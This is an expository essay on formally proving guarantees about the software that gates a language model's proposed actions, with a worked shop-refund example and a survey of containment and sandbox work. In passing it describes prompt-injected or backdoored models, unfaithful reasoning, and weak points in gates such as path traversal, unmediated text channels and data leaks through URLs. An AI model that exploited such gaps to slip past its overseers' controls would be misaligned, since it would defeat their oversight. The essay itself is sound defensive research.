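# Proving the system around a language model instead of the model itself

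## Why the proof is about the surrounding system and not the model

Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking every step, that a program meets a precisely written requirement. Engineers use it for compilers, operating system kernels and other software whose failure would have serious consequences. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers applied it to software built around language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They mostly treat the model as a source of proposals and prove things about the ordinary software that decides what happens to each one, rather than trying to prove that the model is right.

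An online shop might have an assistant that chats with customers and can propose refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The model reads the message and the order, then produces a short record with an action (refund), an order number and an amount (40 euros). Before any money moves, deterministic code called the gate looks up the order, adds the 40 euros to any earlier refunds on it, and compares the total with what the customer paid. It then either calls the payment service or refuses the refund. The gate is part of the surrounding system, which is all the ordinary software that calls the model, reads its output and carries out or refuses what it proposes.

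Suppose somebody proves that this software never lets the refunds on an order exceed the payment. That result holds whether the model works well or a customer has talked it into giving the shop's money away.

### The principle

A guarantee depends on the model if some output of the model could make the guarantee false. The aim is to find guarantees for which no such output exists. In symbols, let T be the set of values the model can return, and let run(o₁, o₂, …) be what the surrounding system does when the model returns those values in that order. A guarantee G is independent of the model when

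∀ o₁, o₂, … ∈ T : G(run(o₁, o₂, …))

The proof also allows any customer message or other input, though the formula omits them. The formula contains no probabilities and nothing about training, so the shop can swap in a different model with the same output type and keep the guarantee without redoing the proof.

The rule that refunds never exceed the payment passes this test. The rule that the shop refunds only goods that arrived broken fails, because a single model output can break it. If the model proposes a 40-euro refund for an intact lamp, the gate can't check the lamp's condition. The shop could instead require that the warehouse scan a returned parcel before any refund goes out. The gate can check the scan record, so this rule passes, but it doesn't guarantee that the goods arrived broken, because the scan doesn't show what is in the parcel.

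*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) compares the approach with older fail-safes that work even when the machine they protect has failed. A reactor's control rods drop by gravity when active control is lost, and a relief valve opens at a set pressure regardless of what raised the pressure.

### What a language model returns, and what a proof about software is

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how the trained model takes a query and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and how the system then selects the next token from that distribution. The system adds that token to the text and repeats the process. It generates refund records this way too, and the difference between 40 euros and 400 may be a single token.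 Training can make the wrong token very unlikely, but nothing in the procedure rules it out.

A formal proof about software starts from a specification, a statement in logic of what the program must do. For a program that sorts lists of numbers, the specification requires the output to be in increasing order and to contain exactly the numbers in the input. A proof covers every possible list, not just the ones a tester tries. The essay *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* describes this coverage as "all possible executions". People write these proofs with tools such as Coq (now named Rocq), Lean or Dafny, which accept an argument only if each step follows from the rules of the logic.

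### Why nobody proves the model correct

"Answer this customer correctly" has no formal specification like the two-clause one for sorting. To write one, someone would have to define in logic what the customer meant, what happened to the lamp, and what a fair shop owes in such a case, then do the same for every other message anyone might send. For this reason, Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, separates two meanings of verification. Semantic verification would establish that a diagnosis or a legal brief is right about the world. Koomullil does not attempt this, since it would need a formal description of the world. Computational verification establishes that a stated formula holds of an output, given the inputs the system received.

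The other obstacle is how the model is built. To prove a program correct, a programmer states what each function requires and delivers, then proves the larger program using only those statements about its parts. A trained model is a long calculation over billions of numbers, called weights, which an optimisation procedure adjusted until the predictions improved. Although the arithmetic is well defined, nobody wrote a part whose job is to read the refund policy, so no such part comes with a statement of what it delivers, and the proof can't be divided in the same way. Researchers have proved narrow numerical facts about small networks, for instance that slight changes to one image leave its label unchanged, but these are far more limited than a claim about everything a large model might write.

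Some properties do have a definition, such as "the model never proposes more than 100 euros". Proving this about the model means following the arithmetic through every layer for every possible message, whereas enforcing the limit outside the model takes one comparison in the gate. I expect that a property of a single output that is precise enough to prove about the model is often precise enough for ordinary code to check.

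Moon and Varshney make the broader claim that every method acting on the model itself remains conditional on learned behaviour. Their evidence is that models with deliberately planted hidden behaviour kept it through standard safety training, written-out reasoning did not match what drove the answer, and protocols for supervising a hostile model reduced the rate of successful attacks but not to zero. This is good evidence against relying on those methods for a guarantee. It does not prove that no future method could do better, but their theorem does not depend on such a proof because it makes no use of the model's behaviour. Statistical bounds on how often a model breaks a rule are a separate line of work with weaker conclusions.

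### Four terms

An untrusted oracle is a component that may return any value of its declared type, and a proof assumes nothing else about it. A proof that treats the shop's model this way must allow for the model proposing a refund of a million euros on an order that does not exist. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a system where a model writes pieces of a running program. It calls the model "byzantine", a distributed computing term for a component that can fail in any way, including maliciously.

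The trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold. It includes the shop's payment records, the written rule and the tool that checked the proof, but not the model, its prompt or its training. If the payment records list 400 euros for a 40-euro lamp, for example, the gate will let 400 euros through.

A safety property is a rule that some bad event never happens, such as "no order receives more in refunds than the customer paid". Any violation shows up in a finite part of the run, so a log that ends with the excess refund is enough to show a breach. A liveness property is a rule that some good event eventually happens, such as "every refund request eventually gets a decision". No finite log can show a breach of that rule, because the decision might still come.

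A system built around an untrusted oracle can guarantee safety much more easily than liveness. If a model proposes nothing but nonsense, the gate refuses every proposal, so the refund limit holds but the customers wait forever. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, makes the same observation about compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. A compiler that rejects every input satisfies his definition of a verified compiler but is useless. Liveness can be proved only where the surrounding system can produce the good event by itself. If a timer passes the request to a human clerk after three refused proposals or a minute without a response, the shop can prove that every request reaches either a decision or the clerk's queue, but not that the clerk will ever handle it.

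### From proof checkers to compilers

The practice of trusting a small checker instead of a large, sophisticated program began in computer mathematics more than fifty years ago. In 1968 the Dutch mathematician N.G. de Bruijn conceived Automath, a language for writing mathematics that a program could check. The de Bruijn criterion, named after him, applies to proof assistants, the programs that help people construct formal proofs. It requires the assistant to store the complete low-level proof so that a small independent program can recheck it. The author of that program can be somebody "who absolutely distrusts the supplied proof", as Paulson (2022) puts it in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*.

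In 1972, Robin Milner's proof checker at Stanford, LCF, ran short of memory because it stored complete proofs. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* recounts how Milner designed its successor at Edinburgh to keep the theorems and discard the steps. Without the steps, a faulty procedure might produce a false theorem, so Milner created ML, a programming language in which "theorem" is a protected data type. The only operations that produce a value of that type are the axioms and inference rules of the logic. Users can write any search procedure they like around this kernel, and the worst a faulty one can do is fail to find a proof. The preface to the 1979 Edinburgh manual, reproduced in Paulson's *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (2012), states that "all values of type thm must be theorems". However, a sceptic has no stored proof to recheck and must trust the kernel.

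Also in 1972, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, considered a malicious user with legitimate access to a shared computer, free to run any program on it. Inspecting all those programs was hopeless, so the study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough to analyze completely. The gate in the shop is a reference monitor, and the requirement to invoke it every time is now called complete mediation.

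Anderson's panel applied the size requirement to a commercial operating system of the day and found 200,000 to 300,000 instructions in place of a small monitor. The panel was equally critical of "tiger teams", specialists who tried to break into systems as a test. Every team it knew of had succeeded, but the panel argued that even a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown. The same problem arises when people infer a guarantee about a language model from testers' failure to make it misbehave.

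A reference monitor checks each action as it happens. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula showed how a computer could instead check an untrusted program once, before running it. The receiving computer publishes a safety policy, and the program's supplier sends a proof that the program obeys it. The receiver itself works out from the code which logical statement needs proving, then checks that the proof establishes it. If someone alters the code or the proof, either the check fails or the program is still safe. Finding the proof may take the supplier ingenuity and a lot of time, but the receiver trusts only its policy and a simple checking algorithm. Once the proof passes, the program runs without further checks.

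CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program prescribes, brought these ideas closest to the present use. Some optimisations are awkward to prove correct. Tristan and Leroy (2008), in *Formal verification of translation validators*, left the optimiser unproved and verified a validator V, a program that takes the original code S and the optimised code C and returns true or false. What they proved has this form:

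V(S, C) = true ⇒ C behaves as S does

The combined compiler runs the optimiser, passes the result to V, and reports an error if V returns false. Since V returns true only if the optimised code is equivalent to the original, the combination never silently produces wrong code. Tristan and Leroy call this theorem trivial, but it means the optimiser can be a black box written in any programming language, and can use probabilistic methods that usually work. V will sometimes reject good code, because no program can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent.

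The validator does need its proof, because a plausible check can miss errors. Tristan and Leroy's validator checks instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions to keep the processor busy. Comparing only the final value of every variable before and after scheduling isn't enough. Suppose one block sets x to 1, and another divides x by zero and then sets x to 1. The comparison would accept them as equivalent, but the second block crashes. Their validator therefore also compares the operations that each block performs along the way. According to *Formally Verified Superblock Scheduling*, its running time was exponential, and the main version of CompCert never adopted it. Work in 2020 fixed the running time.

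The released compiler did adopt an arrangement of this kind for register allocation, the choice of which values to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots. Boulmé and Vandendorpe (2019), in *Embedding Untrusted Imperative ML Oracles into Coq Verified Code*, explain that a valid allocation is hard to find but easy to check, so an unproved oracle finds it and proved code checks it. Programmers can improve the oracle without changing the proof. (The "ML" in the title refers to the family of languages descended from Milner's, not machine learning.) Boulmé (2021), in *Formally Verified Defensive Programming*, develops this into a general method and notes that the theory behind the check is usually much simpler than the theory behind the oracle.

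Boulmé and Vandendorpe also found a problem that matters more for language models than for compilers. CompCert declares its oracle to the proof assistant as a mathematical function, which always gives the same result for the same input, but real code may not. An oracle with a hidden counter can return true on one call and false on the next, and then a theorem that relied on the two results being equal is false of the running program. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, think CompCert is unlikely to have this problem, though they can't quite rule it out. A language model that samples its tokens routinely gives different answers to the same prompt. If the shop's software checked the amount in one reply and then asked the model again for the amount to pay, a proof that assumed the replies were equal would not apply. Boulmé and Vandendorpe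 solve this by describing the oracle as a set of values it may return, with a fresh choice at every call. Their theorems then hold for any value the oracle returns, but don't guarantee that it returns one.

### Guarantees about actions, answers and influence

Applying these inherited ideas to a language model gives three kinds of guarantees. Guarantees about actions, such as the shop's refund limit, come from Anderson's monitor. Moon and Varshney prove that the software around a model emits only permitted effects, whichever typed action the model returns. *LACUNA* has the compiler check each piece of model-written code before it runs, so that the code cannot access resources that the surrounding program cannot.

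Guarantees about answers come from the proof checkers and validators. In *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025), a general-purpose model, GPT-4.1, writes proofs about programs at an average cost of $1.22 per proved lemma, and Rocq's kernel checks them. A wrong proof fails the check, so only the attempt is wasted. A simpler example is a shop where a customer returns part of a large order. The model can propose a list of items whose prices come to 87.50 euros, and the software adds up the prices. This check guarantees the sum, but not that these items were in the parcel.

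The remaining kind of guarantee concerns what can influence what. For example, the shop may want to be sure that nothing in a customer's message can change which bank account receives a refund. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) pursues such guarantees by fixing in advance which input channels may direct an action, based on the channels' labels and never on the model's behaviour. If the model then obeys an instruction planted in a low-trust channel, the result is "a quality failure, not an authority breach". Whether such a rule holds cannot be determined from a log of one run, because checking it requires comparing two runs that differ only in the message to see whether the account changed. The rule is therefore not a safety property in the sense defined above, and it needs a different kind of proof.

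## What a structured output guarantees and what it does not

The guarantees in the previous section hold for every value in T, the set of values the model can return, so the shop must define T before anyone can prove anything about its refunds. If the model answers in ordinary prose, T is the set of all texts. A proof can cover all texts, but the refund rule compares amounts. A reply such as "Of course, we'll send back the half we still owe you" contains no amount, and nobody has formally defined which refund each possible text means.

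Proofs therefore use types. A type is a set of values with a fixed form that a program can recognise and take apart without interpretation, such as whole numbers or calendar dates. A structured output is a model's answer in a form like this. From here on, the shop's model may return only two kinds of value:

Action = Refund(order, amount) | Reply(text)

The bar means "or". The order is an order number, the amount is a positive whole number of dollars, and the text is any string of characters, which the shop shows to the customer. These two typed actions make up the shop's action interface, the only way the model can affect anything outside itself.

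Moon and Varshney's proof starts from such a type. They call a property boundary-enforceable if it can be stated using only the typed action, its outside effect and the system's state. The refund limit is boundary-enforceable, but "the assistant never misleads a customer" isn't, because it depends on what the assistant's words mean.

Programmers who aren't proving anything about their systems also have reason to avoid prose output from a model. UW PLSE's *How To Work With LLMs Without Losing Your Mind* (2026) describes the many ways a model may format its response when returning one simple Python function, including several code blocks that each contain different code. A program can't reliably tell which block to use.

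### How constrained decoding works

A developer can ask for a format in the prompt, show the model examples, or train it further on the format. Scotti, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* that these methods make errors rarer but don't rule them out, so the model may still leave a bracket open. Constrained decoding instead changes how the system selects each token.

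The developer first writes a schema, which lists the fields of the record and their types. Software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which texts are well formed. In JSON, a common text format for records, a refund might look like this:

{"action": "refund", "order": "A-1042", "amount": 30}

While the model generates the record, a parser follows along and keeps track of its place in the grammar. Records can contain other records, so the parser keeps a stack of everything still open. Before each new token, the system uses the parser's state to work out which tokens may come next. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define this set for a text x as

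c(x) = { v ∈ V : xvy ∈ L for some text y }

where V is the model's vocabulary and L is the set of well-formed texts. In words, a token is allowed only if some continuation would still complete the record correctly.

The system then applies a mask to the model's scores for the next token. As *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) writes it, the mask is 0 for an allowed token and minus infinity for any other, which gives every forbidden token a probability of zero. The remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the system divides each by their sum Z:

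P′(v | x) = P(v | x) / Z(x) if v ∈ c(x), and 0 otherwise

It draws a token from this new distribution, adds it to the text, updates the parser and starts again. The model can end its answer only when the record is complete.

Suppose a customer paid $80 for order A-1042 and the shop has already refunded $50. The model has reached the amount in the record, and gives a probability of 50% to "30", 20% to "80" and 30% to words such as "thirty". The mask removes the words, which leaves a total probability Z of 0.7. Dividing by Z raises the probability of "30" to 71% and that of "80" to 29%. Only $30 is left to refund, but the mask allows "80" because it is also a whole number, so the mask has made the wrong amount more likely.

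Testing every token separately would be slow, since some vocabularies have more than 250,000 of them. *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes an engine that stores in advance which tokens the grammar always accepts or always rejects at a given point, and checks only the others during generation. Li and colleagues' method checks the parser's stack only once per step. They note that an earlier system, Syncode, saves time by examining only the beginning of each token, and so lets some invalid tokens through.

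### What the mask guarantees

If the mask is exact, the model can always extend its text to a valid record, and it can stop only when the record is complete. Every completed output therefore parses, whatever probabilities the model assigned.

The mask doesn't guarantee that the output will ever be complete. A text field can continue indefinitely, and Willison, in *OpenAI structured outputs*, quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders on confused models that print "technically valid output forever without ever closing the object". These models stop only at the token limit, which leaves the record incomplete. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* promised a match with the schema only if the model did not refuse the request and nothing cut the response short.

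Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists the same two exceptions and adds that a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization. Anthropic's decoder also doesn't enforce minimum and maximum values. The company's programming tools move these limits into the field's description, where the model can read them, and some of the tools check the finished answer against the original schema. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* supports numeric limits in the schema, so whether the decoder can produce a refund of minus $500 depends on the supplier.

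The shop can avoid relying on these details by parsing every answer itself and rejecting any that fail. It can prove that its parser passes only values of type Action to the rest of the program, which keeps the supplier's decoder out of the trusted base. The mask still reduces failed answers and retries, but the refund limit doesn't depend on it.

Even a perfect mask ensures only that the record has the right form (syntactic validity), not that its content is correct (semantic validity). The order number may not match any order, and the lamp may be intact. OpenAI's guide warns that the model always tries to fit the schema and may invent values when the input is unrelated to it. If Refund were the shop's only action, a customer who asked about opening hours would still trigger a refund proposal. The Reply action lets the model respond to such a question with a valid record that moves no money.

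*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a small model asked to book a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The model returned a valid record that a calendar program would have accepted. The person, date, time and topic were right, but the duration was 180 minutes.

### Whether the constraint makes answers worse

In Ray's calendar test, the model got 91.5% of bookings right when only the prompt asked for the format, and 48.0% when the decoder enforced it. All the records were valid in both cases. On a wider set of tasks with three small models, enforcement raised the share of valid records from 61.5% to 100% and lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. This drop in correct answers overstates the practical loss, because many of the correct answers without enforcement were in malformed records. The share of outputs that were both correct and usable fell only from 12.0%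 to 11.0%.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Its argument holds the prompt, the model's reasoning and the required format fixed, and assumes that the schema permits the correct answer. Masking then divides the probability of each token in that answer by a number no greater than 1, so the probability of the whole answer can't fall. In tests of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, enforcing the schema matched or beat using the same prompt without enforcement. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from restricting the answer itself, for instance to exactly four letters when the task was to join the last letters of four words.

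This argument makes Ray's calendar result puzzling. If the records were all valid without the mask, a mask that removes only invalid text should have changed very little. The decoder's grammar may have excluded texts that the later check would have accepted, such as the same fields in another order, or the two runs may have differed in some other way. Ray attributes such effects to the whole serving software and not just the model, and one of the small models did score differently under two decoding engines.

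Much of the loss may also come from the prompt. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, compared answers with and without the mask under the same prompt. Of the 39 combinations of open model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed one even without the mask, when the prompt only asked for the format. Most of the recent closed models they tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing.

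However, Fan (2026) found in *Capacity, Not Format* that Haiku 4.5's accuracy on hard competition mathematics fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when the prompt required a detailed JSON record. Asking for the same content in prose lowered it by only 8 percentage points. The conflict with Lee and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, since Fan used harder problems and a long schema, and much of the loss came from answers that hit the token limit. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost no accuracy on the same problems. Fan concludes that a format lowers accuracy when the task already takes a model close to its limits. None of these four studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how much accuracy those models lose.

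They do agree on a remedy, letting the model reason in free text before it produces the record. In Fan's tests this recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, solved 60% of the problems when it could reason freely and 10% when it had to answer with only a tool call. The shop can let its model write any text first, as long as no program acts on that text, and apply the mask only to the final record.

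The mask can also change which action the model proposes. Suppose the model starts a refund 60% of the time and a reply 40% of the time. Without a mask, nine tenths of the replies are in valid form but only a tenth of the refunds are, because the model usually writes "the lamp" in place of an order number. Valid refunds then make up 6% of all outputs and valid replies 36%, and the parser rejects the other 58%. If the system instead masks one token at a time, the model still starts a refund 60% of the time, and the mask forces every one into valid form. The shop now receives ten times as many valid refund proposals, with order numbers the model was unlikely to write. A decoder that produces more valid output can therefore also send the gate more bad proposals. Lee and colleagues describe this distortion as a known weakness of token-level masking, although they found that it explains only a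 small part of the loss in accuracy.

### Four checks on a refund

The surrounding system puts every output through four checks, and stops at the first failure. It parses the text, checks the types of the fields, looks up the order, and applies the business rule that total refunds may not exceed the payment. For order A-1042, with $80 paid and $50 already refunded, the results look like this:

| Output | Result |
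| --- | --- |
| A record that breaks off after the order number | Fails the parse |
| Refund(A-1042, "thirty") | Fails the type check, because the amount is not a number |
| Refund(A-1042, −500) | Fails the type check, because the amount is not positive |
| Refund(A-9999, 30) | Fails the lookup, because the order does not exist |
| Refund(A-1042, 40) | Fails the business rule, because 50 + 40 = 90 |
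| Refund(A-1042, 30) | Passes, because 50 + 30 = 80 |

The order of the checks matters because each one relies on those before it. The business rule adds the proposed amount to earlier refunds, which makes sense only if the amount is a number and the order exists. The amount must also be positive, or a refund of minus $500 would pass, since 50 − 500 is less than 80. If the shop recorded that refund, the refund total would be minus $450, and the gate would then allow refunds of up to $530.

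The first two checks need only the model's output, while the other two need the shop's records. The shop could list the valid order numbers in the schema instead of looking them up, but OpenAI allows at most 1,000 listed values per schema. It could list only one customer's orders, but it would then have to prepare a new grammar for each customer. The amount left on an order is harder to set in advance, because it may change while the model is writing. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) studies grammars that change during generation, but it is simpler for the shop to read its records when the gate runs its checks.

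### Narrow and wide interfaces

With only two actions, the proof of the refund limit in the next section has two cases. Reply moves no money, and Refund has two arguments that the gate can compare with the shop's records.

Suppose the shop adds a third action, RunCommand(command), which passes a line of text to the operating system to execute. The type is as precise as before, and every value still parses. But one command could call the payment service directly, and another could change the record of earlier refunds from $50 to zero. To preserve the refund limit, the gate would have to interpret text again, this time code, and work out what each command will do. No program can do this for every possible command. Blocking commands that contain the payment service's address wouldn't be enough, because a command can assemble the address from pieces or download another program that contains it.

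A larger T makes any guarantee harder to prove. Once proved, a guarantee still holds if the shop removes actions from the interface, but it may fail if the shop adds one.

An interface's safety depends more on what the arguments of its actions can express than on how many actions it has. A shop could safely offer fifty actions that each take an order number and a date, but a single action that fetches a web page is riskier. The model can put a customer's address into the URL it requests, so an action that seems only to read can send private data to whoever runs the site. Typed forms alone therefore don't make an interface safe. Moon and Varshney make this point about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, which structures the available actions but provides no formal guarantee about them.

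If the shop needs commands, it can permit a short list of them with checked arguments, which makes the interface narrow again. It can also run them in a sandbox, a restricted environment with no access to the payment service or the shop's records. The refund limit then depends on the sandbox. Moon and Varshney note that engineers audit sandboxes in use but don't formally verify them, and they cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that lay dormant for almost a decade and let programs gain extra privileges. They recommend using a sandbox underneath a verified gate, so that each can limit the damage if the other fails.

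A narrow interface makes the assistant less useful. The shop's model can't exchange a lamp or change a delivery address until somebody adds that action, writes a rule for it and extends the proof to cover it.

### The free text inside a typed record

The type of Reply does not constrain what its text means. The model can return Reply("We have refunded your $80") when nobody has refunded anything, and the output will pass every check. The refund limit still holds, since no money has moved, but the customer has received a false statement from the shop. The gate can limit the length of the text or remove links, but it can't determine whether the text is true.

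The shop could narrow this field too by replacing Reply(text) with Reply(template, order), where the template is one of twenty prepared messages and ordinary software fills in the amounts from the shop's records. A message confirming a refund would then go out only if the records show one, and would state the right amount. But the assistant could no longer answer questions that nobody had prepared for, so a shop might use templates only for messages about money and leave the rest as free text.

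The refund limit also depends on where the text goes next. If the shop only displays it to the customer, it can't move money. But if a clerk's software scans replies for phrases like "refund $80" and pays whatever it finds, Reply becomes a second way to issue refunds, one that bypasses the gate. The same problem arises if another model that can take its own actions reads the text, which is one reason some systems label untrusted text and track where it goes.

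## Proving a rule for every output the model could give

The gate's four checks refused five bad proposals and allowed one good one, but six examples are only a test. A proof has to cover every possible sequence of Action values for as long as the shop stays open. Program verifiers already had a way to do this, because ordinary software also contains parts that nobody can analyse.

Some program verifiers use a statement called "havoc". Donaldson explains in his lecture slides, *Static Program Verification (ctd.)*, that "havoc v" sets the variable v to an arbitrary value. His example sets x to 5 and then applies havoc to x, after which a verifier can't prove either that x equals 5 or that it doesn't. No computer can execute the statement. It lets a verifier replace a piece of code with something that could do everything the code does and more, so a rule that holds for the replacement also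 holds for the code. Leino's *This is Boogie 2* is the standard reference for a verification language that includes havoc.

Moon and Varshney apply havoc to the model. Their Dafny code represents the model as a method, GetActionFromLLM, which has a return type, Action, but no body. The verifier must therefore allow for any value of that type, and for a different value at each call. When the system runs, a small piece of connecting code supplies the real model's output.

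Using a fresh value at each call avoids the problem that Boulmé and Vandendorpe found in CompCert, where a proof could assume that an oracle always returns the same output for the same input. Some other work does not go this far. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) proves that the guarantees of a programming language's type system still hold when programs can ask a model to write more code. It treats the model as an arbitrary function from prompts to programs, but leaves out the model's nondeterminism. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) also ignores the model's internal state and represents only the tool calls the model can emit. On the model's side, it assumes only that the surrounding system can intercept each call before it takes effect.

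### The refund proof

For each order o, let paid(o) be what the customer paid and refunded(o) the total that the gate has recorded. The statement to prove is

refunded(o) ≤ paid(o) for every order o

A statement that holds at the start and still holds after every step is an invariant. Each step of the shop's software looks like this:

```
action := any value of type Action
if action is Refund(order, amount):
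    if order exists and refunded(order) + amount ≤ paid(order):
        refunded(order) := refunded(order) + amount
        pay(order, amount)
if action is Reply(text):
    show(text)
```

The proof is by induction. At the start the shop has refunded nothing and every order's paid amount is at least zero, so the statement holds. Suppose it holds before some step, and let the model return any action. If the gate permits a refund, the order's new total is refunded(order) + amount, which the gate has checked is at most paid(order). The totals of other orders don't change. If the gate refuses the refund, or the action is a reply, no total changes. The statement therefore still holds after the step, and so after any number of steps.

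The model appears only in the first line of the proof, where its output can be any value, and the proof uses nothing else about it. The proof relies on one inequality, which the gate tests directly.

The proof also makes assumptions about the rest of the shop. One is that paid(o) never falls. If the customer's bank reverses the $80 payment after a $50 refund, the statement becomes false even though the model did nothing. Another is that nothing else happens between the gate's test and its update. Two copies of the gate could both read that $50 of the $80 has been refunded and both approve another $30, bringing the total to $110. The shop has to prevent this with a lock or a database transaction. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) verifies a small gate for agent frameworks that also processes decisions in sequence. The paper proves the logic for one decision at a time, then separately checks the real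 concurrent code for a limited number of interleavings. This work found two defects that testing had missed.

A subtler weakness is that the proof never uses the fact that the amount is positive. If the type check had allowed the refund of minus $500 on order A-1042, the gate could later have permitted a $530 refund. The recorded total would be $80, and the invariant would hold throughout. But if the payment service ignored the negative payment, the customer would have received $580 in refunds on an $80 order.

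The invariant covers only the shop's records, which no longer match the money sent. The proof can be repaired with a second invariant, refunded(o) = sent(o), where sent(o) is the money that has left the shop for order o. Each permitted refund adds the same positive amount to both sides, so every step preserves the equality. Together, the two invariants give sent(o) ≤ paid(o), which is the property the shop wanted.

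### The containment theorem

Moon and Varshney's theorem extends this kind of proof to any surrounding system and states its policy in terms of what leaves the system. They describe such a system as a labeled transition system

T = (S, A, E, s⁰, →)

S is the set of states, A the set of typed actions the model can return, E the set of boundary events, and s⁰ the initial state. The arrow marks a possible step, in which action a takes the system from state s to state s′ and produces event e. A boundary event is something the system does to the outside world. The shop's boundary events are pay(order, amount), show(text), and a "no effect" event for refused proposals. Every state must have at least one possible step for every action, so that no model output leaves the system's behaviour undefined.

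A policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that each step must satisfy. For the shop, Π requires that whenever e is pay(order, amount), the money already sent for that order plus the new amount is at most the original payment for the order. The negative refund above would eventually lead to a violation, because the policy limits the money actually sent, not the amount recorded in the shop's notes.

The theorem compares two transition systems with the same actions. The abstract one, M, is a short specification that a person can read, and the concrete one, I, models the software in operation. In the shop, M could store one number per order, the amount left to refund. I could store the original payment and a list of past refunds, all in cents. A relation R says which states correspond: the number in M must equal the payment minus the sum of the list. A relation Q does the same for events, so that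 pay(A-1042, $30) corresponds to a payment of 3,000 cents. I refines M if three conditions hold:

- R1: The initial states correspond.
- R2: Whenever two states correspond and I takes a step with action a, M can take a step with the same action, such that the events correspond and the new states correspond too.
- R3: For each such pair of steps, if the step in M satisfies the abstract policy, the step in I satisfies the concrete policy.

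R2 exposes mistakes in the software. Suppose the software pays out the last $30 but doesn't add the refund to its list. The amount left in M drops to zero, but in I the payment minus the listed refunds is still $30. The new states don't correspond, so the proof fails and Dafny reports the failure.

The theorem has two assumptions. A1 is that every step of M satisfies the abstract policy for every possible sequence of actions. A2 is that I refines M. Together they imply that every step of I satisfies the concrete policy, whatever model supplies the actions.

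The proof starts with an arbitrary run of I. The initial states correspond by R1. If M receives the same actions that the model gave I, then R2 guarantees a matching step of M for each step of I, and these steps form a complete run of M. Every step of that run is safe by A1, so every step of I's run is safe by R3. The proof also covers a model that chooses at random, because its choices in any run form one sequence of actions, and A1 covers all sequences.

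This argument is standard in program verification, and the hard part is establishing the assumptions. A1 can be proved by induction on the simpler system, as in the refund proof. A2 takes more work because it involves the details of the software. Moon and Varshney apply the theorem to a running system through a corollary, which adds the condition that every outside effect appears among the events of I. This condition is complete mediation, which they call effect exclusivity, and their proof assumes it.

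### The proof for PocketFlow, and a wider interface

Moon and Varshney apply the theorem to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents (programs in which a model chooses a series of actions). A PocketFlow agent is a graph of nodes, and the action from the current node determines which edge the program follows next. They verified the loop that follows these edges, for an interface with four types of action. Their policy lets the agent read only files under a workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take another step only while it is below a fixed limit.

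The Dafny proof has one lemma for R1 and another for the step-by-step correspondence. Its invariant includes the policy and other conditions, for instance that the length of the recorded history matches the step counter. Inductive proofs often need such additions because the argument for each step can use only what the invariant guarantees about the state before that step.

In four runs of the process on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents, Dafny verified each path through the loop in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, so a specification may not mean what it should. Dafny then compiled the verified loop to Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the compiled program recorded only permitted events.

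To Moon and Varshney's knowledge, this is the first such proof for an agent framework, but its policy is modest. The tool rule checks only that a tool is on the list, not what arguments it receives, so if a refund tool were listed, the policy would permit a refund of any size. The file rule, as the published lemma states it, requires only that a path begin with the workspace's path, so /workspace/../secrets would satisfy it unless other code resolves the dots first. Both weaknesses are in the policy. The theorem applies to any policy about actions, events and states, so the shop could add its refund rule to the policy.

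Other projects make the same assumption about the model without a proof of this kind. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents software that records and limits what agents do on a personal computer, and assumes an agent may produce any output. The paper supports its five invariants with proof sketches and adversarial tests, and leaves machine-checked proofs to future work.

An agent that can run any command on a computer is a harder case, because no gate can predict what every command will do from its text. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system, holds back its network requests, and records its calls to the operating system. It translates these calls into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as copying or uploading a file, and checks each action against a policy written in Lean. It applies the changes to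 the real files only if the policy permits them.

The policy depends on what has happened before. In one example, the gate allows an agent to upload a harmless report. The agent then copies a confidential file over the report and tries to upload it again. The gate refuses the same command this time because the copy has marked the report as sensitive. As in the refund proof, a refused action leaves the recorded security state unchanged. Lean can verify by induction that no sequence of abstract actions, however long, leads to a state that the policy's author has declared bad.

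On two benchmarks for coding agents, this system blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks through databases or background programs that the system doesn't trace, and harmful commands that break no rule about files, networks or privileges. The proofs start from the abstract actions. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation from operating system calls to these actions on many generated cases but did not prove it correct, so a call that the translation misses could let a forbidden upload through. Their agent can do far more than one with four action types, but its guarantee depends on much more unproved software.

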